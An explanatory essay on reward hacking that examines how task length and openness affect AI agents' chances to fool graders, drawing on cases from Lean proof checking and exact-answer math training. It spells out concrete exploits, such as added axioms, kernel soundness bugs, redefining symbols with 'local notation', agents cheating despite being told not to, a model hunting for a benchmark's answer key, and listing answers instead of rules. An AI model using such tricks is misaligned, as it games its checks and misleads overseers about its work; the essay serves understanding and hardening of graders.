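# How Task Openness and Length Affect the Ways an AI Can Fool Its Grader

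## What is reward hacking, and what would it mean for the chances to do it to grow?

Reward hacking means earning a high score on a task without doing the work that the task's author meant it to require. Researchers also call it specification gaming, and people do it too. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who copies someone else's homework and gets a good mark for correct answers without learning the material. The teacher wanted the student to learn, but marked the answers because that is what a teacher has time to check.

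AI developers are in much the same position. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists some of the stand-ins they use: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's output) for working code. Whether such stand-ins get easier to fool as tasks become longer and vaguer depends a good deal on what "easier" means.

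### Agents, episodes and graders

An agent here is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files or search the web, and that chooses what to do at each step. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the final score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses the standard notation, in which an episode opens with a prompt $x$. At each step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$ (in practice, everything that has happened so far) and takes an action $a_t$, such as a reply, a code edit or a command, which leads to a new state. This continues up to step $H$, where $H$ is called the horizon. The sequence $(s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$ is the trajectory.

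A grader is anything that turns the agent's work into a score, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a human or another model. A training score computed by a fixed rule, such as matching a known answer, is called a verifiable reward. When no fixed rule is adequate, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, and give it a rubric, a written list of criteria. They may also use a held-out test, which the agent never sees, to check whether the visible score reflects real work.

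During reinforcement learning, the score changes the agent, whereas during testing it is only reported. The developer runs many episodes, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. Because the algorithm uses only the score, it reinforces tricks and real work equally when they earn the same score. Rogero calls it almost tautological that successful cheating during training strengthens the tendency to cheat.

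### The exploitable surface

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to set up a virtual display on a server so that a standard command would report three screen resolutions. Agents instructed to cheat found three ways to pass without a display. They built empty software packages with the right names, started a dummy process with the display server's name, or replaced the reporting command with a script that printed the three expected lines. Each of these is an exploit, a particular way to pass a grader without doing the intended work.

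Let $A$ be the set of all episodes that the grader would accept, and $T$ the set that the author would accept after seeing everything that happened. The exploitable surface is the difference $A \setminus T$, the episodes that the grader would accept and the author would not. (The opposite difference, $T \setminus A$, is good work that the grader rejects. Repairs that shrink one difference can easily enlarge the other.) *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for single answers. Its dangerous region contains every answer $c$ that the grader accepts, $A(c) = 1$, but that is wrong, $T(c) = 0$.

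The surface is defined over whole episodes instead of answers because an answer can be right even when the AI hasn't done the intended work. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-software company Cursor, Jain examined agents whose task was to fix old bugs in public software. Many of them looked up the published fix and copied it. The copied fix works, but the test was supposed to measure debugging. Jain adds that such searching may be a legitimate part of the job in other tests. $T$ is therefore somebody's judgment about what the task is for, and the author of a vague task may not have made that judgment until a strange case turns up.

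Asking merely whether the surface is empty gets one almost nowhere. The first formal definition of reward hacking came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a true reward and its stand-in "hackable" if there are two policies (ways of behaving) $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

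where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average totals that a policy earns under the two rewards. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each truly worth 1 point. If the stand-in pays only for the attic, then cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen by 1 to 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. If the stand-in pays for attic and bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though it still ignores the kitchen. That looks encouraging, but it depends on the robot having only a few fixed policies to choose from. Once policies may include chance, Skalse and colleagues prove that every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

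So nearly every practical grader is hackable in this sense. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this doesn't determine whether the trained agent behaves well or badly. Any claim that the chances for reward hacking grow needs a finer measure than whether a grader is hackable.

### Four quantities

At least four things might grow: the exploits that exist, those a given agent can find, those it tries, and those that earn the score. Here are invented numbers for one agent on two tasks, with 100 episodes of each.

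| | Short task | Long task |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that exist | 4 | 40 |
| Exploits the agent can find | 3 | 10 |
| Episodes in which it tries one | 30 | 20 |
| Episodes in which one earns the score | 24 | 5 |

The long task has ten times as many loopholes as the short one, but fewer of its episodes end in an undeserved pass. The attempt rate, the share of episodes in which the agent tries an exploit whether or not it works, falls from 30 percent on the short task to 20 percent on the long one. The success rate of exploits, the share of all episodes in which an exploit earns the score, falls by almost four fifths, from 24 percent to 5 percent. This may simply be because the long task's grader has several stages and a trick has to get past all of them.

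A grader can have a flaw that training never finds. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, reports that a false acceptance tied to the word "python" cut a model's share of correct first answers from 85.6 percent to 0.6 percent. Training never picked up another flaw, which fired only half the time, because the advantage it gave was too small. For the same reason, a search for exploits gives only a minimum count. Zeng and colleagues had three leading models attack 1,860 command-line tasks and found working exploits in 409 of them, or 22 percent. The other 78 percent may be sound, or may have flaws that those three models missed.

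(There is also an awkward question about what "one exploit" is. A fake package with a different version number is a different episode, but hardly a different exploit. Zeng and colleagues distinguish exploits by the part of the environment they target, which is sensible, but a finer or coarser grouping would give another count.)

Propensity is how inclined a model is to use an exploit within its reach, and it comes into play between finding an exploit and trying it. An attempt rate mixes propensity with ability, since a model that never cheats may not have noticed the opportunity. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tried to separate the two by using exploits that take little skill. In one of their tasks, the model must summarise an article, but the file is empty and the grader checks only the format, so a made-up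 summary passes. They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement training on reasoning, and the trained models exploited the tasks 32 to 170 percent more often, in relative terms. The tasks were the same, so the surface hadn't changed. Some of the rise reflects ability, though, because some of the models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat before the training. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known exploits in its tasks so that software can flag each use automatically. This makes the measurement clean, but the planted exploits may not resemble the ones developers leave by accident.

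Attempts at reward hacking can also far outnumber successes. Rogero recounts an Anthropic investigation of BrowseComp, a test of hard web-search questions, in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking and looked for the answer key. Anthropic documented eighteen such attempts, two of which succeeded.

### Per task, per episode, per success

Even for a single quantity, the choice of denominator can reverse the trend. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, with ten episodes each, and passes 30 of the 100 episodes, 18 by honest work and 12 by exploits. If the 12 exploited passes are spread across six of the tasks, then exploits succeed on 60 percent of tasks and in 12 percent of episodes, and account for 40 percent of successful episodes. If the tasks are then made harder, so that honest passes drop from 18 to 3 and exploited passes from 12 to 9, hacking falls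 from 12 to 9 percent of all episodes but rises from 40 to 75 percent of successful ones.

Real results have the same ambiguity. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments on 102 tasks from the benchmark Terminal Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol was told to cheat and given three tries per task. It succeeded on 68.6 percent of tasks but in only 43.5 percent of tries. If all tasks had been equally easy to cheat on, three independent tries at that rate would have succeeded on about 82 percent of them, so the successes must have clustered on certain tasks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, hints about publicly known exploits left the rate per try at 23.2 percent but raised the rate per task from 37.3 to 46.1 percent. Whether the hints helped depends on which rate is used, because they spread the same amount of cheating over more tasks.

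Jain's figures also need careful reading because they cover different sets of episodes. Claude Opus 4.8 Max found the published fix on the web in 57 percent of 731 episodes, and in the software's stored history in 9 percent. Jain's headline figure, 63 percent, is the share of *successful* episodes in which the model retrieved a fix by any route. The retrieval rates for all episodes and for successful ones are close partly because this model passed 87 percent of the tasks. They could differ widely for a model that rarely passes.

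### Openness and horizon

Openness is how much a task leaves unspecified, either about what counts as success or about which actions the agent may take. A request for a moving short story has an open goal, even if the model can only type. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) describes truly open-ended tasks in this sense, as having diverse outputs and no unambiguous criteria. A sudoku has a closed goal, but if the agent has web access and the instructions don't mention it, the actions are open because it is unclear whether the agent may use a solver site.

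*AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar distinction between reward hacks that exploit a faulty scoring rule and those where the rule is reasonable but the environment has too few constraints. Krakovna and colleagues describe an example of the first kind, in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. It earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. The bug fixes in the stored history are an example of the second kind. A developer has to rewrite the reward in the first case and close off the environment in the second. *AI Finds A Way* acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, because the rule and the environment specify the task together.

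Horizon is the length of an episode, and it can also be measured in several ways, including steps, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), lines of code and hours of human work. These measures can differ widely for the same run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) follows a run with 98 actions over 22 minutes that changed only two things in the outside world, and cites a vending-machine simulation that uses over 20 million tokens on simple decisions. It also distinguishes the horizon a task requires from the horizon of a particular run, since repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) therefore defines an intrinsic horizon, the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need to finish. Measuring human working time also avoids counting an agent's failed attempts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes the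 common measure of ability based on it, which is the length of task, in human time, that an agent completes at a fixed reliability such as 50 percent.

The distinction matters more for reward hacking because cheating changes the length of a run. An agent that copies the answer in step five finishes early, so a plot of hacking against observed steps could show many hacks in short runs even if the agents hacked because their assigned tasks were long. The relevant length is therefore the number of steps an honest solution would take.

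### Doing and checking

Length and openness both affect how hard the work is to check. In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to verify. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, and fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests saves people from tediously inspecting code. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

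A quick check is not necessarily a complete one. Wei's list of what makes a task verifiable has separate entries for how fast the check is and how closely it tracks quality, and the second determines how much an AI can exploit. He writes that a layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works, but seeing photos load doesn't show whether the site leaks passwords or loses data under heavy traffic. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the general point that passing every check does not certify that work is right, though failing one is good evidence that it is wrong. Cost matters indirectly, because developers settle for a partial check when a complete one is too expensive. It is only one of the obstacles, and *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that "hard to verify" isn't a single category.

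Wei's examples happen to fill all four combinations of length and openness of goal:

| | Closed goal | Open goal |
|---|---|---|
| Short | A sudoku. The rules settle whether a grid is right. | A brief essay. Facts take long to check, and readers may disagree about quality. |
| Long | A BrowseComp question. The search may cover hundreds of websites, but the answer is short and easy to check. | A website like Instagram. Building it takes a team years, and a quick look covers little of what it should do. |

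A long formal proof belongs next to BrowseComp in the table because a proof checker can verify every step by rule. The table leaves out how open the agent's actions are, which also matters. BrowseComp has closed goals, but the agent can browse the open web, which is how Claude Opus 4.6 could search for the answer key.

Much of the literature compares only the top-left and bottom-right corners. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) defines short-horizon plans as 5 to 30 actions in bounded environments and long-horizon plans as 50 to 500 or more in open-ended ones. If agents cheat more in the second group, the cause could be length, openness, or both. Separating the two effects requires evidence from the other two corners, which are long tasks with closed goals and short tasks with open ones.

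## How completely can a formal proof be checked?

Formal proofs are nearly pure examples of long tasks with closed goals, and some run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Cheating is mostly less of a problem for them than we would expect if length alone multiplied the ways to cheat. It usually exploits the wording of the problem or the software around the checker, and neither kind of cheating depends much on the proof's length.

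### Statement, proof term and kernel

Much of the AI work on formal proof uses Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant (software for writing and checking proofs). Programmers give each piece of data a type, such as "whole number" or "text". Lean extends the idea to mathematics, so that a statement is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type. Here is a complete example:

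```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states that if $p$ and $q$ both hold, then $q$ and $p$ both hold. The second line is the proof term, a function that takes a proof `h` of "$p$ and $q$" and pairs its halves in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, computes the type of each piece. `h.right` is a proof of $q$ and `h.left` is a proof of $p$, so the pair is a proof of "$q$ and $p$", and the term matches the statement. If the halves were in their original order, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the term.

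Hardly anyone writes long proof terms by hand. People and models write tactics, which are commands like "simplify this" or "use induction on $n$", and Lean runs them to build the term. Tactics can be complicated and buggy, but an unintentional bug in a tactic produces a term that the kernel rejects. Anyone relying on the theorem therefore has to trust the kernel, but not the tactics or the AI that chose them.

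### What length changes

Suppose that each of the kernel's rules leads only from true statements to true statements. Then a one-step proof has a true conclusion, and if every proof of $n$ steps has a true conclusion, so does every proof of $n+1$ steps. By induction, this holds for proofs of any length. A human referee may skim page 200, but the kernel applies the same rules to every step. Longer proofs take more computing time to check.

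Long proofs can also be checked in pieces, because once the kernel has accepted a lemma, later steps need only its statement. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a theorem-proving model from the Chinese company Meituan that saves memory during a search by keeping in view only the statements of the lemmas it has already proved, not their proofs. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), the company Math, Inc. used its Gauss system to produce about 200,000 lines of Lean that verify the prize-winning proofs on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. A reader can rely on those theorems without reading all 200,000 lines, but must read the theorems' statements and the definitions they use.

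Even if the kernel has a flaw, exploiting it hardly requires a long proof. Lean has a statement called `False`, which should have no proof, and from a proof of `False` any other statement follows in one more line. A flaw that lets someone prove `False` in twenty lines therefore works equally well for an easy exercise and a famous conjecture. A longer proof mainly makes those twenty lines harder for human readers to notice.

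### What stays open to exploitation

The kernel certifies that a term proves a formal statement, given certain definitions and axioms. It cannot check that the formal statement matches the intended one, and this is its most basic weakness. *FormalRx* (2026) gives an example where the original theorem concerns the product of two functions but the Lean version has their sum. Other mistakes are harder to see. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers and that Lean defines 2/0 as 0, so a formula copied faithfully from a textbook can change its meaning. The paper also describes a problem about the smallest period of a sequence. The formal hypothesis said that no smaller period existed, but under the formal definition one always did. The problem therefore had a trivial proof, because anything follows from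 an impossible hypothesis.

A cheat can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The line `axiom cheat : False` is enough to prove every theorem in the file.

A related problem comes from `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof in Lean. Benchmark makers use it to mark the theorem that a model should prove. But Lean then treats the unproved theorem as an available fact, so a model could cite the statement it was supposed to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted` instead, which displays the statement without making it available for citation.

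Compiled evaluation adds to the software one has to trust. Some proofs depend on calculations that the kernel performs slowly. The tactic `native_decide` runs them as a compiled program instead and accepts the result as an axiom. The proof then depends on the correctness of the compiler and of any fast substitutes that programmers have attached to Lean's functions. If someone attaches a substitute that returns "true" to a function that should return "false", the compiled program and the kernel give different results, which makes it possible to prove `False`.

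Finally, the kernel can have bugs. In January 2026, Hanson used low-level code to pass −4,294,967,296 to the kernel as if it were a natural number (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*). The kernel accepted that this number was neither less than or equal to 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor greater than it, and this contradiction yielded a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited the kernel's handling of certain nested data types. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a small proof of `False` three days later, and that Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

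Flaws in code outside the kernel can also allow false proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another false proof that relies on a flaw in a function that cuts pieces out of text. The security company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code, which suggests that such flaws will become easier for everyone to find, including people or models that would exploit them.

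### Comparing a submission with a trusted statement

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are built to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For honest proofs, the blue check marks in Lean's editor are normally enough. A stronger check is the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. A normal proof uses at most three standard axioms. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the proof relies on a placeholder. In recent versions of Lean, a name containing `_native` means that the proof relies on compiled evaluation.

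For proofs from an untrusted source, the manual recommends a tool called comparator, which works as follows:

1. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file with the theorem's statement and a placeholder where the proof should go.
2. The untrusted party submits a solution file, and comparator builds it inside a sandbox, so that code hidden in the file can't tamper with the rest of the system.
3. Comparator exports the resulting proof term as plain data that cannot run any code.
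4. Outside the sandbox, it compares the two statements, including all the definitions behind them, rejects any axiom not on a permitted list, and runs the term through one or more kernels.

This deals with added axioms, placeholders, compiled evaluation, and solutions that change what a symbol means. An older tool, SafeVerify, also compares a submission with a target file, but its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, warns that it doesn't protect against code that alters files during compilation. SafeVerify accepted Hanson's false proof.

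Comparator still depends on the kernels. *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" worked even against comparator. A separately written kernel, nanoda, didn't have that bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. A second kernel therefore adds less protection than it might seem to, because a false proof can pass both kernels even when their bugs differ. Comparator's strictest mode now requires a proof to pass several independently written kernels, some of them formally verified.

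*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet between Max, who has worked on formal methods for about eight years, and Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code. Max bets that within a year someone will post an AI-generated proof that passes comparator but contains a flaw that takes experienced Lean programmers at least 48 hours to find. He reasons that AI companies will train models on Lean, and that training keeps producing models that cheat. Thomas bets against him, although he also expects more kernel bugs. He argues that the exported proof is a finite, inert object that reviewers can examine in many ways, and that hacks tend to be brittle. For example, the faulty data type in the Collatz "disproof" triggers an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary source code.

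Thomas does worry about enormous proofs, because a small exploit is much harder to find in one than in a short proof. His argument also assumes that people will inspect the proof. That is realistic for a famous conjecture, but during training a model may submit thousands of proofs that nobody reads, so the automatic check has to catch exploits without human help.

### Models that got past weaker checks

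The documented cases from training and testing involve graders much weaker than comparator. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that affected `apply?`, a tactic that searches for a useful lemma. Under certain conditions, the tactic reported success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked in the ordinary way, and Lean did not show its usual warning about placeholders. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in 2025 relied on this bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites the same episode to argue for auditing proofs at the kernel level instead of rewarding any proof that compiles.

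The LongCat team has the best data on how models cheat proof checkers. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of training problems that their grader marked as solved rose sharply. The grader checked that the file compiled and that the wording of the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit everything else in the file. The team eventually catalogued nine kinds of cheating, which they illustrate with a competition problem. The problem is to prove that a set contains every positive integer, given that it contains all positive divisors of $2025^n - 15^n$ for each of its members $n$. If the file defines the year 2025 separately, a cheating model can redefine "year" as 15. The difference is then $15^n - 15^n = 0$, which every positive integer divides, so the theorem follows immediately.

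The team then wrote a stricter check that compares the structure of the submission with that of the original problem, and resumed training from step 80. They tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

| Proofs that pass | Model trained with the weak check | Model trained with the strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 | 715 |
| Compilation and wording of the theorem | 999 | 702 |
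| All of these and the strict check | 286 | 499 |

The first model would have scored 97.6 percent under the weak check, but only 27.9 percent of its submissions passed the strict one. So about seven in ten of the proofs the weak check would have accepted were fake. The second model scored lower under the weak check but produced far more real proofs. It still wrote 203 proofs that only the weak check would accept. Some of these may be honest proofs that broke a strict rule, but probably not all. If some were exploits, repairing the check reduced how often exploits succeeded much more than how often models attempted them.

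In September 2026, Google DeepMind researchers led by Davide Paglieri published a case study of 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro (summarised by tbreak and in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). The researchers told the agents not to cheat and set them to work on 71 formal problems, some of them unsolved conjectures. After the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the grader, which blocked four Lean commands but not `local notation`, a command that changes what a symbol stands for (The Next Web, *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*). The agent could make a theorem trivial by redefining its symbols, without changing its text. The exploit spread through a shared library of accepted proofs, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems.

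Only 14 percent of the agents used the exploit, but they took 48 percent of the problems, because each problem closed as soon as anyone solved it. The kernel worked correctly, since each submission did prove the altered statement. Comparator would have caught the change, because it compares the definitions behind the text. The exploit took no more effort on an open conjecture than on an exercise. The agents used it on the problems that were still unsolved after an hour of honest work, so difficulty probably affected when they cheated, though it did not affect how many exploits there were.

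### How often the formal statement is wrong

A kernel cannot correct a challenge file that contains the wrong statement, and wrong statements are common. *Sage* (2026) uses two labelled collections of Lean translations. In one, 289 of 859 (34 percent) are unfaithful to the original, and in the other, 2,610 of 3,752 (70 percent) are incorrect. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary practice, since the collections exist to test automatic judges and need many bad examples.

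*FormalEvolve* (2026) gives an error rate closer to the one a developer would face. It reports a manual check of translations that a judge had already approved, 50 from each of three methods. Of these, 42, 43 and 43 were fully faithful, so roughly one approved statement in seven was still wrong or incomplete. The samples are small, but the result matters for any system in which a model writes both the statement and the proof. LongCat's pipeline, for instance, uses votes from two language models to decide whether a translation is faithful, so the grader as a whole has the weaknesses of an LLM judge, however strict the kernel is.

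Published benchmarks have errors too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five well-known benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and got 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero, and the same problem can appear in several versions. But 398 findings came with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong. Half of those concerned axioms or placeholders in one benchmark, ProverBench.

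Such errors don't always help a model. The researchers picked 20 problems with proven faults that made them impossible. Two models solved none of them, then solved three and two of the corrected versions. Statements that are too weak do help, and pass rates fell when other researchers repaired those in the benchmark ProofNet. One weak statement led to a spurious breakthrough, when Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Problem 124 from Paul Erdős's list of open problems. The formal version was weaker than what Erdős had meant, and nobody had noticed until the system found an easy proof. This kind of result doesn't depend on a model's propensity to cheat, because an honest prover given the same statement would also have proved it.

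Automatic checks for faithfulness are improving, but they have trade-offs. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for known types of error, it caught 91 percent of them, but about three quarters of its alarms were false. *Fyan* (2026) describes a more structured audit, which rejected 39 statements that earlier labels had accepted. Ten of those rejections were false alarms, while others exposed real faults, such as a missing condition that made the theorem false. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) describes a method that checks whether a statement implies a set of related theorems and whether they imply it in turn. Its verdicts agree with those of experts 98.8 percent of the time, but someone must first supply the right related theorems.

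The work of checking the translation depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release from the summer of 2026 in which a reader can check the translation by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. Without a formal proof, readers have more to check. When an OpenAI model solved an Erdős problem about distances between points in the plane in May 2026, outside mathematicians had to verify the argument itself.

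### What people judged in the proofs of autumn 2026

The mechanical part of checking a proof can now go quickly. OpenAI (2026), in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, reports that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on October 18 and formalized the proof in Lean the next day. After that, nobody needed to search the argument for gaps. A mathematician still had to confirm that the Lean theorem matched the original conjecture, but that is a much smaller job.

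People have more to check in OpenAI's proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof's significance depends heavily on its definitions. Lean can establish that an object with certain formal properties exists, but physicists and mathematicians have to decide whether those properties are what they mean by a quantum Yang–Mills theory. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on.

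Credit was also disputed for OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can "blow up", with speeds that become infinite. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean all but guarantees that the proof is correct. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge were using. OpenAI denied this, and the Lean file contains no evidence either way.

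## How can a task with one exact answer still be gamed?

The usual grader for a mathematics problem only compares the model's final answer with a stored one, whereas a proof checker examines every step. Wrong answers seldom pass, so a model that can only write text has few ways to exploit the grader. The remaining failures are mostly right answers that the model didn't work out, along with some mistakes in the comparison. An agent with tools may also be able to change the question or look up the answer.

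### From a written solution to a reward

*Checking the Checkers* sets out the usual training procedure. For each problem, the model writes a group of $G$ solutions. A program extracts the final answer from each one, strips away formatting and compares the result with the reference answer. The simplest programs compare the two as text. Others also compare them as numbers, within a small tolerance, or use algebra software to recognise that $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$ are the same. A match earns a reward $r_i$ of 1, and anything else earns 0. A common training algorithm, GRPO, then gives each solution an "advantage" relative to its group:

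$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If four of eight solutions match, each match has an advantage of +1 and each miss has −1. If only one matches, its advantage is +2.65. The algorithm makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely, so it reinforces rare successes most strongly, including lucky ones.

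### Guessing

A random guess at a four-option question is right 25 percent of the time. There are 900 three-digit integers, from 100 to 999, so a random guess at one of them is right about 0.11 percent of the time. In a group of eight guesses, the chance of at least one lucky hit is $1-(3/4)^8$, or 90 percent, for the four-option question, and $1-(899/900)^8$, or 0.9 percent, for the integer. (An agent that may resubmit after seeing its score can do better than this.)

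Whether training turns guessing into a habit depends on how often the model would be right by reasoning. A random guess on a four-option question is right 25 percent of the time. A model that solves 60 percent of these questions by reasoning would score lower by guessing, but a model that solves only 5 percent would score five times as high. When the answer is a three-digit integer, a random guess is right only about 0.1 percent of the time, so even very poor reasoning scores higher.

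Developers therefore remove or rewrite questions that a model could answer by guessing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that drops yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions, questions with few plausible answers (such as the rank of a matrix), and questions with very common answers like 0, 1 or π. The report's stated reason is that a model rewarded for guesses stops developing long derivations. *FEVO* (2025), a paper on a finance model, describes converting multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones instead.

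But models don't guess at random, so a large set of possible answers protects less against guessing than it would if they did. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, made a small model answer competition problems without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each. The correct answer was among them for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. One of the benchmarks was AIME, a contest whose answers are integers from 0 to 999, where 64 different random guesses would include the right answer only 6.4 percent of the time. The researchers suspect the model had memorised some answers from its original training text.

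A model can also guess an answer and then check whether it fits the question. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) finds that models do this on science benchmarks and conjectures that training on final answers encourages it, since guessing and checking always beats giving up. The conjecture is plausible, but nobody has yet run the controlled training experiment the paper proposes.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

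Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which happens to be correct. Mang and colleagues use this as an example of numerical coincidence, one of six kinds of faulty reasoning they found behind correct answers. The most common kind was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ when $x$ might be zero. In the "miracle steps" of the paper's title, the model gets stuck and then suddenly writes down the right result.

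Such a solution is good enough for a task author who needs only the number, but one who wants to train reasoning has rewarded an answer reached without it. The researchers also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 problems that their small model had only ever "solved" by bad reasoning. GPT-5 used faulty reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini in 12 of its 25. The researchers picked the 32 problems for this fault, so these rates are a poor guide to how often it occurs on ordinary problems.

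*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic test for one kind of fake reasoning. The model gets descriptions of some trains and must write a rule that separates the eastbound ones from the westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The same rule can be written in many ways, so the ordinary checker tests only whether the submitted rule labels the given trains correctly. A model can therefore pass by listing the answers: train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound, and so on. To catch this, the researchers ran each submission again on the same puzzle with the trains and cars renamed. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of answers fails because it relies on the old names.

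They gave each model 250 puzzles at each of four levels of difficulty and counted the submissions that passed the first check but failed the second:

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

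Listing the trains would pass the ordinary checker on all 1,000 puzzles, so the exploit was equally available at every difficulty level, but models used it more as the puzzles got harder. GPT-5 nano solved 99 percent of the basic puzzles honestly and 3 percent of the hard ones, where it cheated on 184 of 250. It also produced nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts in the study, so the pooled trend mostly reflects the behavior of one small model.

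Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to training with verifiable rewards, because models without such training produced none. The comparison is suggestive at best, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and one model that had this training, OLMo-3 32B, never cheated. However, OLMo-3.1 had more of the same training and did cheat.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker and one with the renaming check. With the ordinary checker, the ordinary reward and the reward under renaming rose together until about step 250. Then the ordinary reward kept climbing while the reward under renaming levelled off, and the gap reached 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check, there was almost no gap. This is one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle,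 but only the checker differed between them.

### Errors in the comparison

Programs often make mistakes when comparing two short answers. A false negative is a correct answer that the grader rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on models' answers to mathematics problems. Over 99 percent of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14 percent of correct answers. Some rejections involve subtle differences, such as 3 hours versus 180 minutes.

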